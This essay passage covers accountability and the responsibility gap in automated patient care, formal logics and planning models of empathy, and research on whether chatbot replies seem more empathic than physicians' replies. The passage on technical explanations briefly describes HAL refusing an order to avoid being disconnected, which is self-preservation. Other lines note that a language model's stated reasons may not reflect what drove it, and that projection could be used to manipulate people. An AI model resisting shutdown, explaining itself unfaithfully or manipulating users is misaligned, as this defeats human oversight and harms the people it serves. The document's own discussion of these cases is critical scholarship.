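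- Fairness: the judge never blames a party that followed the protocol.
- Completeness: whenever the goal fails because someone broke the protocol, the judge issues a verdict at least as specific as the designers required.

In the strictest form, every verdict has to name at least one individual culprit.

Suppose a hospital requires its portal to forward each fever report to the duty nurse, who must return a signed receipt. If a report reaches the portal but no receipt comes back, a fair judge cannot tell whether the portal failed to forward the report or the nurse failed to acknowledge it. The hospital could instead require the portal to post each report on a secure noticeboard that the nurse has to check. When a receipt is missing, the judge can then look at the board. The nurse broke the rules if the report is there, and the portal did if it is not. The noticeboard lets the judge identify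 who caused a failure, though it does not prevent failures.

This is an achievement, because designers can prove that a protocol has the property before anyone uses it. But the definition covers only breaches of the protocol. The patient in intensive care may have reported a temperature of 37.2 °C, received the message that the rules prescribed for it, and followed the advice. If so, nobody broke a rule and the judge has nobody to name, even though the family's complaint is that the rules were bad.

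### Answering to a forum

In 2007 the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a professional body. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For the hospital, the forum might be a regulator or an inquest.

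Causal models contain no forum, so an investigator could calculate everyone's degree of blame without speaking to any of them. The cryptographers' judge is closer to a forum, but it only inspects a record and does not ask the accused party for reasons or let them give any.

The right kind of reasons must also do more than report how a decision came about. Pearce (2024), in *Logic, Accountability and Design*, distinguishes technical explanations from justifications, which appeal to moral values and social norms. His example of a technical explanation is an imagined exchange with HAL, the computer in the film *2001*. HAL refuses an order from the astronaut Dave, explaining that Dave plans to disconnect it and that this would cut the mission's chance of success to 0.05%. Dave could accept that figure and still deny that the mission matters more than his life.

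In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), an influential essay, the British philosopher P. F. Strawson tied responsibility to the feelings with which people respond to one another's good or ill will, including resentment, gratitude and forgiveness. Someone who treads on my hand by accident may hurt me as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but I have reason to resent only the second person. Some pleas, such as "he didn't realise", show that an act expressed no ill will. Others, such as "he's only a small child", show that resentment would be out of place however he acted. Strawson contrasted these feelings with an objective attitude, in which we treat a person as something to manage, cure or train.

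Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula handles many ordinary excuses well. "I didn't know" changes the probabilities, "I had no choice" removes the alternatives, and "it would have killed me" raises the cost. But the formula applies to anything with probabilities and preferences, so it would also assign a degree of blameworthiness to a chess program that sacrificed a rook. Someone must first decide whether it makes sense to blame the agent at all. The formula also doesn't account for forgiveness. If the patient forgives the nurse who set the threshold, their relationship changes in an important way, but the probabilities and costs stay the same.

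A logician could add variables for resentment and forgiveness, and some formal work on responsibility already models agents with different degrees of aversion to guilt. Such models might describe how people's feelings change after an apology. But a person can be accountable in Bovens's sense without anyone feeling anything. For example, a minister who answers for someone else's mistake may face no resentment.

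### Who answers for automated care?

Wagner's working definition of care includes being answerable for how one interprets and meets a patient's needs, as well as responding to those needs as they arise and attending to the patient as a particular person. He therefore objects mainly to systems that replace contact with clinicians, and accepts that systems that only assist clinicians may be valuable.

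Some of his evidence concerns what patients want. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues randomly assigned patients to scenarios of ordinary care, AI-assisted care supervised by a physician, or care by AI alone. Patients in the AI-only group reported less trust and satisfaction. In focus groups run by Richardson and colleagues, patients wanted physicians to oversee AI, and wanted to be able to opt out and to dispute its recommendations. These findings show that patients value having a person who answers to them. Whether a machine could ever answer to patients in the same way is a separate question, which depends on whether it could be a moral agent.

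A popular compromise is hybrid care, in which the machine handles information and a human supplies the sympathy and takes responsibility. Wagner doubts that the work divides so neatly. He describes a clinic whose portal summarises a patient's account of his symptoms and suggests how urgent the case is. A busy doctor may start from the summary and confirm its checklist without asking the patient to tell his story. She remains officially answerable, but she may be unable to justify a recommendation whose basis she cannot see. Some systems also keep learning after installation, so by the time she is asked about a recommendation, the system may no longer behave as it did when it made it. Wagner reports a more hopeful view from Prince and Lim, who think clinicians can protect patients' autonomy despite this opacity if they discuss the machine's output openly within a relationship of trust.

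Wagner also criticises ethics-by-design, which means building ethical principles into a system during development. Principles chosen in advance may give little guidance on a crowded ward, and clinicians may think that the developers have already dealt with the moral questions. Responsibility then shifts towards people who never meet the patient. This is a good objection to relying on design alone, but designers can also make it easier to hold someone answerable, for instance by naming a clinician on every message, giving patients a quick way to reach her, and keeping a copy of the system version that produced each recommendation. Wagner calls for governance and design that keep human answerability clear, so he rejects ethics-by-design only as a substitute for clinicians' own judgement.

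His largest claim is that hospitals will gradually come to accept correct procedure as good care because that is what machines can provide. This is plausible, but the studies he cites mostly record patients' reactions to particular forms of care. Testing the prediction would require following hospitals for years and comparing those that automated their check-ins with those that didn't.

### The responsibility gap

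A named clinician can answer for a system only if it is fair to ask her to. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that with machines that learn, it often is not:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it sufficiently.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine often cannot, because its behaviour depends on what it learns in use.
3. So they are not responsible for what it then does.
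4. The machine is not responsible either.
5. So nobody is.

Matthias called this a responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose such a weapon bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could make unexpected choices. The officer who sent it did not choose that target, and punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that fighting a just war requires someone to be responsible for such deaths, and concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

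The argument's obvious weakness is its first premise. A dog's owner can know that it bites without being able to predict whom it will bite. Similarly, a hospital may know roughly how often its system fails patients even if it cannot predict which ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that automated check-ins miss serious infections in 3 of every 1,000 patients and nurses' calls miss them in 1. Among 1,000 patients, the chance of at least one missed infection is about 95% with the system and 63% with the nurses. If we ignore costs, the hospital's blameworthiness for that outcome under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition is 0.32.

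For any particular patient, the same calculation gives only 0.003 − 0.001 = 0.002. That number would be no comfort to the man in intensive care, and it would be a bad defence for the hospital, because the hospital made one decision about all its patients. The hospital has to justify choosing the system, given what it knew or should have known about the errors.

Institutions can also decide in advance who will answer for harm. The law already makes employers liable for many wrongs their employees commit at work, even when the employer did nothing wrong, and a hospital could accept the same liability for its software. This would secure compensation and an explanation for the family, but it would not show that anyone deserved blame, which was Sparrow's concern. If the hospital instead makes a junior nurse answerable for a system she has no power to change, it creates what the anthropologist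 Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The nurse takes the blame and shields the hospital and its software, much as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash.

Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that technology creates no responsibility gap, because responsibility is a flexible set of practices that can extend to machines. People already respond to a faulty system by criticising, restricting and correcting it, much as they respond to one another. This covers part of what people want when they hold someone responsible, since the family presumably wants the hospital to prevent a recurrence. But correcting a system is close to what Strawson called the objective attitude, and it would not give the family anyone who could apologise to them.

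Institutions can therefore close the gap in answerability if they choose to. A gap in blame may sometimes remain when everybody took reasonable care and the system still caused terrible harm. The same is true of surgery and bridge-building, and people don't take it as proof that those practices are unethical.

### Can a forum be modelled?

Bovens's relation has a definite structure, and researchers on multi-agent systems (groups of programs that interact with one another) have begun to formalise it. Matteo Baldoni, Cristina Baroglio and colleagues write A(*x*, *y*, *r*, *u*) to mean that *x* is accountable to *y* for bringing about *u* when *r* holds. For example, the portal's operator might be accountable to the duty nurse for forwarding a report within the hour when a patient reports a fever. A fuller model of a forum could add rules like these:

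- If *u* fails and *y* asks why, *x* ought to give its reasons.
- If *x* gives no reasons, or *y* rejects them, *y* may impose a penalty.
- *y* ought not to impose a penalty before hearing *x*.

The duty to explain a failure is a contrary-to-duty obligation, so a model of accountability needs one of the successors to standard deontic logic. Programs can also carry out the whole accountability procedure. For example, one program can request another's records, find that a report is missing, and cut off the other's access. This is useful where thousands of programs exchange messages too quickly for people to supervise them.

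The rules do not specify when *y* should reject the reasons. A program can check that an account arrived on time and matches the records. But the family wants to know whether 38 °C was a sensible threshold for a man just out of surgery, and judging the answer takes moral reasoning. If the account comes from a language model, the forum must also consider that the stated reasons may have had no effect on what the model did.

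The model also assumes that *y* is entitled to ask. In practice, this is often the main dispute. The software company may refuse to show the family its code, and the hospital may insist that it answers only to the regulator. A formula can record the outcome once a court has decided.

Penalties raise a different problem. Cutting off a program's access may change what it does, especially if its designers built it to avoid losing access, but it is doubtful that the program loses anything. It could still be accountable in Bovens's sense, because answerability depends less on an actor's inner states than on its relationships with others. A hospital has no feelings, but it can answer for its acts because it has officers who can explain them, money to pay damages, and the power to change its procedures. A legislature could give a check-in program the same legal status, but someone would still have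 to pay the damages and decide whether to change the program. In practice, the family would again be dealing with the hospital or the software company.

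## Can empathy be written as a formula or a plan?

Mrs Adams is afraid of warfarin but not of her new tablets, because she doesn't know that they are warfarin. To understand her fear, we have to track both what she believes and what is true. Logicians do this with a belief operator, which works like the O of deontic logic but with different worlds. A person believes *p* if *p* holds in every world she considers possible. In some worlds Mrs Adams considers possible, her tablets are not warfarin, so she does not believe that they are. Belief operators can also be nested, so a formula can express what a nurse believes about what Mrs Adams believes.

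Researchers have used such operators to define emotions, and to write programs that plan how to help a particular person.

### Emotions built from beliefs and desires

In 1988 Ortony, Clore and Collins published a psychological theory that distinguishes 22 types of emotion by what triggers them. They hoped it would let AI systems reason about emotions, and it became more popular with computer scientists than with psychologists. Adam, Herzig and Longin (2009), in *A logical formalization of the OCC theory of emotions*, translated all the types except love and hate into logic. The main operators are:

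- Bel_i φ: *i* believes that φ, without any doubt.
- Prob_i φ: *i* thinks φ more probable than not.
- Des_i φ: φ is desirable for *i*.
- Idl φ: φ is ideally the case, according to law, custom or morality.

Further operators deal with time and action. Some of the resulting definitions are short:

- Joy_i φ = Bel_i φ ∧ Des_i φ
- Distress_i φ = Bel_i φ ∧ Des_i ¬φ
- Fear_i φ = Prob_i φ ∧ ¬Bel_i φ ∧ Des_i ¬φ

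By these definitions, a driver who thinks she will probably run out of petrol feels fear, and when the car stops she feels distress. Pride also depends on ideals. A woman who saves a drowning child is proud if she believes that saving him was the ideal thing to do and that she had been likely to fail, but not if she thought it would be easy.

Emotions about other people's fortunes combine one person's beliefs and desires with another's:

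- SorryFor(*i*, *j*, φ) = Bel_i φ ∧ Bel_i Des_j ¬φ ∧ Des_i ¬Bel_j φ
- Gloating(*i*, *j*, φ) = Bel_i φ ∧ Bel_i Des_j ¬φ ∧ Des_i Bel_j φ

Whether *i* is sorry for *j* or gloating, *i* believes that φ has happened and that *j* wants it not to have happened. The difference is that *i* wants *j* not to believe φ when sorry, and to believe it when gloating.

Exact definitions have consequences that one can prove. In this logic, an agent cannot feel sorry for someone and gloat over him about the same event, because axiom D applies to desires as well as obligations. It also follows, plausibly, that an agent with no desires or ideals has no emotions. But the logic implies that an angry agent always believes he is angry, which seems wrong because people can be angry without realising it.

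### A doctor with bad news

The following case is not in the paper by Adam and colleagues. Let *i* be a doctor, let *j* be her patient, and let φ mean that he has cancer:

1. Bel_i φ (she has seen the test results)
2. Bel_i Des_j ¬φ (she believes that he wants to be free of cancer)
3. Des_i Bel_j φ (she wants him to know, so that he can choose a treatment)
4. So Gloating(*i*, *j*, φ). (lines 1 to 3 and the definition)
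5. So she is not sorry for him. (line 4 and axiom D)

The definitions also include cases they should exclude. A surgeon who has left a swab inside a patient and hopes the patient never finds out counts as feeling sorry for the patient.

Adam and colleagues explain the last part of the definitions in a footnote. They use Bel_j φ to represent the event's happening to *j*, so Des_i Bel_j φ is supposed to mean that *i* welcomes its happening to *j*. This works for one of their examples, a man who feels sorry for the victims of a natural disaster, because people generally notice a disaster that happens to them. It fails when someone has suffered a misfortune but doesn't yet know it, like a patient whose doctor hasn't yet shared the diagnosis. They do consider the worry that it is odd to be sorry for someone about something he will never learn, and suggest adding the condition that *i* thinks *j*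 will probably learn it. The doctor is about to tell her patient, so this condition would not change the result in her case.

A natural repair is to ask what *i* wants to be true instead of what *i* wants *j* to believe. Being sorry would then end in Des_i ¬φ and gloating in Des_i φ. The doctor wishes that her patient did not have cancer, so she is now sorry for him. But the repair has costs:

- The surgeon still counts as sorry for his patient. He wishes he had not left the swab there, even if he is only worried about being sued, and the formula doesn't say for whose sake he wishes it.
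- Winners gloat. In this logic, anyone who desires something also desires whatever it implies. If two friends apply for one job, the woman who gets it wanted to get it, which implies that her friend does not, so she counts as gloating over her friend.
- The doctor's wishes combine badly. She wants her patient not to have cancer, and she wants him to believe that he has it. The logic joins separate desires together, so it follows that she wants him to be healthy and to believe that he has cancer.

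The absurd combined wish has the same source as Chisholm's paradox. The doctor wants her patient to know about his cancer *given that he has it*, just as Jones ought to keep quiet given that he is not going. Adam and colleagues use standard deontic logic for desires, though they mention that wanting two things separately does not always mean wanting both together. For example, a man may want to marry Ann and want to marry Beth without wanting to marry both.

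One could defend the original definitions by denying that line 3 expresses the doctor's wish. In the worlds she likes best, the patient is healthy and does not think he is ill, so strictly she desires that he not believe φ. The original formula then correctly implies that she is sorry for him. But a program that took her wishes from this logic would represent her as wanting him not to believe that he has cancer. It would have no formula for her wish to tell him, and it might help her hide the diagnosis.

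Ranking worlds, as Hansson did for obligations, solves part of the problem. Azimipour and Naumov (2021), in *If You're Happy, Then You Know It*, define sadness in this way. A person is sad about something if she knows it is true, it could have been false, and she prefers every world in which it is false to every world in which it is true. The doctor's case, which they do not discuss either, needs three worlds, from best to worst:

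1. The patient is healthy.
2. He is ill and knows it.
3. He is ill and does not know it.

The doctor is now sad that her patient is ill, and she can still prefer that he know. After she tells him, he is sad too. She is no longer happy about his sadness, but she isn't sad about it either, because the definition requires her to prefer every world in which he is not sad, including the one in which he is ill but doesn't know it. She would be sad about his sadness if the definition compared only the best world in which he is sad with the best world in which he is not. However, Azimipour and Naumov proved that their axioms yield exactly the valid formulas about happiness and sadness under their own definitions, and someone would have to prove this again for new definitions.

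### Planning from Alice's point of view

Even a correct definition of the doctor's sorrow would not be enough for her to work out what to do next. Shvo and McIlraith (2019), in *Towards Empathetic Planning*, treat empathy as a planning problem, in which a program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. The doctor's wish to inform her patient would be easy to express as a planning problem. His illness is part of the starting situation, and the goal is for him to believe he has it.

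Their main example is Alice, who has panic disorder and agoraphobia. A crowded bus is the fastest way to her work, but she could not bring herself to board it, so she walks. Another bus takes a similar route and is nearly empty, but she believes that it is crowded too. If *o* is her virtual assistant and *a* is Alice, the assistant starts with these beliefs:

- B_o ¬crowded(other bus)
- B_o B_a crowded(other bus)

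(The paper prints the two beliefs the wrong way round, evidently by mistake.)

To reason from Alice's point of view, the assistant uses an operation called projection. It keeps only the statements of the form "Alice believes that …" and removes those words from each. This leaves a description of the world as Alice sees it, in which both buses are crowded and the best plan is to walk. In the assistant's own description, the other bus is nearly empty, but Alice will not board it until she knows this. The best plan is therefore to tell her so that she can take that bus.

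For comparison, Shvo and McIlraith describe a "sympathetic" assistant that assumes Alice sees the world as it does. It tells her to take the crowded bus, a plan she cannot carry out.

An assistant does not have to know everything about Alice to help her get to work. Shvo and McIlraith call an assistant "selectively task-empathetic" if the best plans it finds by projection are exactly the best plans Alice could find for herself. This is a sensible limit on what empathy requires, but an assistant can predict Alice's plans without understanding her. It might wrongly think she avoids the crowded bus because she cannot afford the fare. It would still predict that she will walk, and so pass the test for this journey, but it might then lend her the fare and send her to the crowded bus she wants to avoid.

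Shvo and McIlraith rule out such a mistake by assuming that the assistant has an accurate model of Alice's preferences. When they compute plans, they also assume it knows all the relevant facts. These are strong assumptions, because finding out what another person fears is a large part of cognitive empathy. In another scenario, Alice visits her grandmother Rose, who is 91, hears badly and is ashamed to ask people to speak up. The assistant discreetly messages Alice to talk louder. It can do so because the researchers have heavily penalised any plan in which Rose has to ask.

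They tested the idea on 40 people, who read 12 short scenarios and rated the assistant on a five-point scale. The average rating for taking Alice's perspective was 4.21 for the empathetic assistant and 1.72 for the one that assumed Alice shared its view. Participants agreed that the assistant would be helpful in 82% of their ratings for the empathetic scenarios. The difference between the two assistants is large, but the other assistant was easy to outperform. It recommends a crowded bus to a woman who panics in crowds, and in another scenario sends her down a dark, deserted street although she wants to feel safe. The participants also judged written suggestions on behalf of an imaginary woman rather than using the assistant themselves.

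The assistant's concern for Alice comes from its goal. It looks for plans that get her to work because Shvo and McIlraith made her goal its own. They warn that someone could use the same techniques to manipulate people, and want assistive agents to be benevolent by design. A swindler's program could use projection in the same way to take money from a victim's bank account.

### An agent with a sympathetic face

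Alice's assistant received its information about her in advance, but a program can also infer something about a user's feelings from the conversation. Ochs, Pelachaud and Sadek (2008), in *An Empathic Virtual Dialog Agent to Improve Human-Machine Interaction*, built a talking head that helps people with their email. It works out what the user is trying to do from what she asks, and applies rules such as these:

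- If her intention succeeds, she may feel satisfaction.
- If it fails, she may feel frustration.
- If it fails and she has no other way to achieve it, she may feel sadness.
- If it fails because the agent misunderstood her, she may feel anger.

The agent then shows the corresponding emotion on its face. If a user asks to be put through to somebody, which the agent cannot do, it looks sad. The rules came partly from psychological theory and partly from recordings of people talking to automated services. The recordings contained no examples of positive emotions.

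Eighteen people tried three versions of the agent. One showed no emotion, one followed the rules, and one showed emotions that did not fit the situation, such as satisfaction when a request failed. People found the agent that followed the rules more cheerful, jovial and expressive than the one without emotion. They did not find it significantly more compassionate or pleasant, although with so few participants the test could have missed a modest difference. The agent with the wrong emotions did worst, and people found it more irritating and colder than the one without emotion.

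So the rules were good enough to avoid the harm done by a badly timed smile. That is useful in an email program, but there is little evidence that users felt the agent cared about them.

### A number for concern

Other researchers have left emotions out and represented concern by the weight an agent gives to another's interests. In *Implementing Argumentation-enabled Empathic Agents*, Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren (2018) deliberately chose a definition of empathy without emotion. In their example, one program selects advertisements and another represents the person who will see them. A vodka advertisement is worth 3 to the advertiser and −100 to the viewer, while a university advertisement is worth 1 to the advertiser and 10 to the viewer. Because their interests conflict, the advertiser shows the university advertisement, which has the higher combined value, unless a rule that both accept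 permits the vodka advertisement.

A more recent model makes the degree of concern adjustable. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, work in active inference, a framework in which an agent chooses actions to minimise a quantity called expected free energy (*G*). In their experiments this is simply the expected payoff with a minus sign. An agent scores each action by

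*G*_social = (1 − λ) *G*_self + λ *G*_other

where λ is its degree of concern. At 0 it considers only its own payoff, and at 1 only its partner's. A separate part of the program predicts what the partner will do.

The agents repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Learning to predict its partner did not lead an agent to cooperate when λ was 0. When both agents had a high enough λ, they cooperated steadily. If one agent cared much more than the other, the less caring agent exploited the more caring one.

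The formula helps to explain the exploitation. In a single round, if an agent with a λ of 0.3 expects its partner to cooperate, cooperating is worth 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 3 = 3 and defecting is worth 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 = 3.5, so it does better to defect. If it expects its partner to defect, cooperating is worth 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 and defecting is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1, so it does better to cooperate. It therefore lets defectors exploit it, because cooperating with one lowers its own payoff by only 1 point and raises the defector's by 4. Most people's sympathy depends on how the other person has behaved, and a fixed λ leaves this out.

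The experiments show that predicting someone can be separated from caring about him in a working program, as it is in the swindler. Albarracin and colleagues also consider giving the partner's payoff a negative weight, which they interpret as spite. A negative weight is closer to what gloating involves than a desire for somebody to know the truth is.

### What the models cover

All these systems represent something about another person's beliefs, wishes or interests, but a researcher has usually supplied that information. Learning it from behaviour is harder, and some recent work focuses on it. Albarracin and colleagues' agents can estimate from earlier rounds how cooperative and caring their partners are. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) proposes a framework for reconstructing another agent's policy, the way it chooses its actions. Both draw on simulation theory, which holds that people understand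 others by imagining themselves in the other person's place and using their own decision-making. This method may mislead an agent about people unlike it. A program with no fear of crowds, for example, would need to learn about Alice's fear in some other way.

The models represent empathic concern as a desire, a goal or a number. Each reasonably describes part of that concern, and a program that acts on one can be helpful. But in each case the designers decide how much the agent cares and about whom.

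None of the models covers affective empathy, the sharing of another person's feeling. Shvo and McIlraith say they leave it out, as do Albarracin and colleagues. The email agent copies only the expression that might go with a feeling. According to *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026), building systems that handle both cognitive and affective empathy "remains a significant challenge".

The emotion logic might seem able to fill the gap, because one can put its definition of distress inside itself:

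Distress_i Distress_j φ = Bel_i Distress_j φ ∧ Des_i ¬Distress_j φ

This means that *i* believes *j* is distressed about φ and wants *j* not to be. It describes being troubled by someone's distress, which is closer to concern than to sharing a feeling. It is also a poor guide to action, because *j*'s distress is defined as believing φ and wanting it to be false. A program designed to end the cancer patient's distress could try to get him cured, but it could also succeed by hiding the diagnosis or persuading him not to mind having cancer.

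## Is it empathy if nothing is felt?

Affective empathy is sharing another person's feeling, so by definition a machine that feels nothing does not have it. It is less clear whether a patient loses anything when a sympathetic reply comes from such a machine. Critics who think she loses something disagree about what it is.

### The argument from attunement

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (*In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, 2021) accept that machines may become good at cognitive empathy. They think a machine can never have clinical empathy, in which a doctor or nurse uses her own emotions to imagine what a moment feels like to a particular patient.

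This kind of empathy has practical benefits. A patient may sound anxious when she mentions that her headache "just kept coming back", and say more only if the doctor seems to notice the anxiety. Patients ignore about half of medical recommendations. They are more likely to follow advice from a doctor they trust, and they tend to trust doctors who seem worried when they hear something worrying. Cancer patients also cope better if they felt that the doctor who discussed the diagnosis empathised with them.

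The argument that machines cannot provide this is roughly:

1. To empathise with a patient, one has to pick out what matters to her from a mass of other information.
2. In people, emotional resonance guides this attention. A clinician responds to the patient's changes of mood, which direct what she imagines and asks next.
3. An AI system has no emotions. It can only represent a hypothetical patient and apply rules to the data about the real one.
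4. So an AI system cannot empathise with a patient.

One could reply that good predictions might direct a machine's attention as well as emotions direct a nurse's. Montemayor and colleagues call this substitute "empathy\*" and deny that it is attention at all. They say that the machine does not intend to help anyone, so it can only "care" for people by accident.

They also say their argument does not depend on consciousness, meaning what an experience is like. The patient has to feel that someone is empathising with her, but the clinician needs no special inner experience, as long as she is an emotional being who follows how the patient's feelings change. They would make the same objection to a conscious machine built from computer chips.

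This makes it harder to show that machine empathy is impossible in principle. If the machine's problem is that nothing reliably directs its attention to what matters to the patient, rather than that it has no inner experience, only experiments can show what would fix it. Its successes would not be accidental either. A smoke alarm has no wish to save anyone, but it goes off in a fire because it was built to, and a system trained to notice anxious patients notices them because of its training.

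Montemayor and colleagues also argue, drawing on Wittgenstein, that people do not recognise that a man is sad by observing his expression, matching it to the state they are in when they look like that, and inferring that he is in the same state. They claim that machines have no other method. This was doubtful even in 2021, because a network can learn to recognise frightened messages from labelled examples without using any inner states of its own as a comparison.

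### Impossible or wrong?

Montemayor and colleagues conclude that empathic AI is "either impossible or unethical", which are separate claims. The benefits of empathy they describe depend on what the patient perceives, so a convincing imitation might produce some of them. They object on ethical grounds partly because this would deceive the patient. A person with dementia might take comfort from a machine she believes to be a caring companion, but they think this fails to respect her. They would prefer supervised visits from real pets or technology that connects her with other people.

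A patient who knows she is talking to a machine is not deceived in this way. Montemayor and colleagues accept that a program which helps her reflect on her feelings, like a clever diary, might do her good. But they object to calling it empathy, because health systems are short of money and the word could lead people to expect less from human staff. This is a prediction about institutions, much like Wagner's, and whether machines can empathise does not settle whether it is true.

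### Effort and recognition

People often like a machine's sympathetic reply until they learn where it came from. Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, offers two explanations. One is that they can no longer believe anybody shares their pain or joy. The other is that people have limited time and emotional energy, so someone who uses them to empathise with you shows that you matter to her. A machine gives up neither when it replies and, as Rubin and colleagues add, would respond with similar enthusiasm to anyone else.

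A nurse's phone call to Mrs Adams at the end of a twelve-hour shift means more than an automated message with the same words. But the effort seems to be evidence that the nurse cares rather than part of caring. A mother who sympathises with her son effortlessly does not love him less than one who has to try. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, make a similar point with an experiment by Hasson and colleagues. People who learned to think of empathy as unlimited became more empathic and more willing to hug a member of another group. The people they hugged would probably not have valued the hug less if they had known this.

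Tagesson and Stenseke also imagine a system devoted to one person that grows closer to her over time. This would address the complaint that machines treat everyone alike, though a company could still run a million copies, each devoted to a different customer.

Their reply to Perry's other explanation is that attitudes can change. People whom Pataranutaporn and colleagues led to believe that a chatbot had a caring motive found it more empathetic than people who believed it had a manipulative motive or none. This shows that people's beliefs affect how they experience a chatbot, but not that the chatbot cares. Tagesson and Stenseke observe that a parent's empathy has value even if the child doubts that it is genuine. But by the same reasoning, trust cannot make up for a lack of real care.

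*The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, argues that a chatbot lacks what the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel called recognition, which is more basic than empathy. Two people recognise each other when each treats the other as a person and knows that the other does the same. In Hegel's best-known example, a master gets no satisfaction from his slave's respect because he does not regard the slave as someone whose respect counts. The article argues that honesty and respect for a patient's autonomy presuppose recognition, so patients are entitled to expect it from whoever treats them. A chatbot cannot give recognition but is designed to sound as if it does.

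The objection applies mainly to systems that replace or imitate a clinician, since people don't mind that a leaflet about warfarin doesn't recognise them. Designers could avoid the imitation by removing phrases such as "I'm so sorry to hear that", but patients may then like the replies less.

### In defence of simulated empathy

*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) leaves open whether a machine can be empathic and asks whether its expressions of empathy help people. It suggests that they could make more people feel heard and cared for. People are often more willing to confide in a virtual agent than in a person because they worry less about being judged, and one study found that they felt just as good after confiding in a virtual agent as after confiding in a person.

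Inzlicht and colleagues also argue that machines avoid some human failings. People tend to avoid empathising with strangers, tire of empathising, favour their own ethnic or religious group, and bend rules for those they feel sorry for. ChatGPT did none of these things when the researchers tried prompts based on classic experiments. But these were informal trials of one system, and a model can have prejudices that a few conversations do not reveal, as Delphi's answers about poor and homeless people showed.

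Perry objects to the impartiality that Inzlicht and colleagues praise, because a machine that is equally kind to everyone singles nobody out. Inzlicht and colleagues acknowledge this and list other dangers. People who get used to tireless sympathy may find their friends' sympathy disappointing, or lose the habit of giving it. A company could use a sympathetic machine to manipulate its customers. Unconditional support might also encourage someone who wants to exploit a partner. Inzlicht and colleagues insist that users should always know they are talking to a machine.

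Another reply is that the critics define empathy wrongly. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (Howcroft, Benford and colleagues, 2026) reports that in health care, empathy usually means understanding a patient's emotional experience, without sharing it, and communicating that understanding. This definition does not automatically exclude a machine that feels nothing. The word has changed meaning before, since it comes from a German term that the philosopher Robert Vischer coined in 1873 for projecting oneself into a work of art.

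The same machine can count as empathic under one definition of empathy and not under another. Schaich Borg and Read (2024), in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?*, quote a definition that requires conscious awareness of what the other person's state feels like. Under that definition, a machine that has never felt fear could not empathise with Mrs Adams's fear of warfarin. They also quote the view that only the receiver can judge empathy, which would make the machine empathic if Mrs Adams feels understood.

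Schaich Borg and Read advise designers to ask which abilities each use requires, and compare three medical uses:

- A system that answers medical questions has to reply in a way that leaves patients willing to follow the advice and ask again.
- An assistant for elderly or disabled people also has to be sensitive to each user's needs, beliefs and vulnerabilities.
- A care provider, such as a therapist, has to make patients feel truly cared for, and some writers think this requires real feelings in response to their suffering.

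This is sensible advice, and it limits the dispute to the cases where it matters. Mrs Adams may not care whether anything feels sorry for her if she only wants to know whether she can take aspirin with her tablets, but she may care a great deal if she is grieving for her husband. Rubin and colleagues similarly expect AI to be more useful to therapy patients who want practical techniques than to those who want human connection.

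### What readers prefer

Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 in which people rated the empathy of replies from chatbots and healthcare professionals. In 13 of the studies, raters found at least one chatbot more empathic than the professionals. Both exceptions concerned dermatology. When the team pooled the 13 studies with usable data, chatbots scored 0.87 standard deviations higher than professionals (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). This means a chatbot's reply would have about a 73% chance of seeming more empathic than a professional's.

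A smaller analysis, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, pooled four studies and estimated the advantage at 1.02 standard deviations, with a wide interval of 0.44 to 1.60.

Results varied widely around this average, and Howcroft and colleagues rated the risk of bias as serious in six of the 15 studies and moderate in the rest. Only one study used a validated questionnaire for empathy. It found the smallest advantage for a chatbot, 0.15 standard deviations, but covered only four patient emails. Clinicians replied to their own patients, with access to their records, in only two studies. The professionals scored 0.99 standard deviations higher in one, and the chatbot scored 0.48 higher in the other. Two studies are too few to support a conclusion, but they suggest that chatbots may do best when compared with doctors who are answering strangers.

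Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, separated the effect of the words from the effect of knowing who wrote them. They took 65 questions from an online forum, each with one reply from a physician and one from ChatGPT. Each of 1,454 participants read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient, and rated the reply's empathy from 1 to 5. The researchers told participants at random that the author was a physician or a chatbot, whichever it really was. The average ratings were:

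| Actual author | Participants told "physician" | Participants told "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The chatbot label lowered the rating by 0.35 points for the chatbot's replies and 0.25 for the physicians'. Changing the actual author made a difference of about 1 point under either label. Readers therefore preferred correctly labelled chatbot replies to correctly labelled physician replies, which is evidence against Perry's view that knowing the source destroys the effect. But her view may hold for other kinds of conversation. Howcroft and colleagues mention online emotional-support chats in which AI-assisted replies lost their advantage once users learned that AI was involved. People seeking emotional support may care more about who is listening than people with a question about their blood pressure do.

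Research assistants who did not know who had written the replies rated how rushed they seemed on a scale from 1 to 3. The physicians' replies scored 2.42 and the chatbot's 1.11. The chatbot's replies also contained more reassurance and more acknowledgement of the patient's feelings. Physicians who answer strangers' questions on a forum have little time, while a chatbot can write several careful paragraphs in seconds. In one study that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, ChatGPT's advantage over plastic surgeons and their colleagues was no longer statistically significant when its answers were brief.

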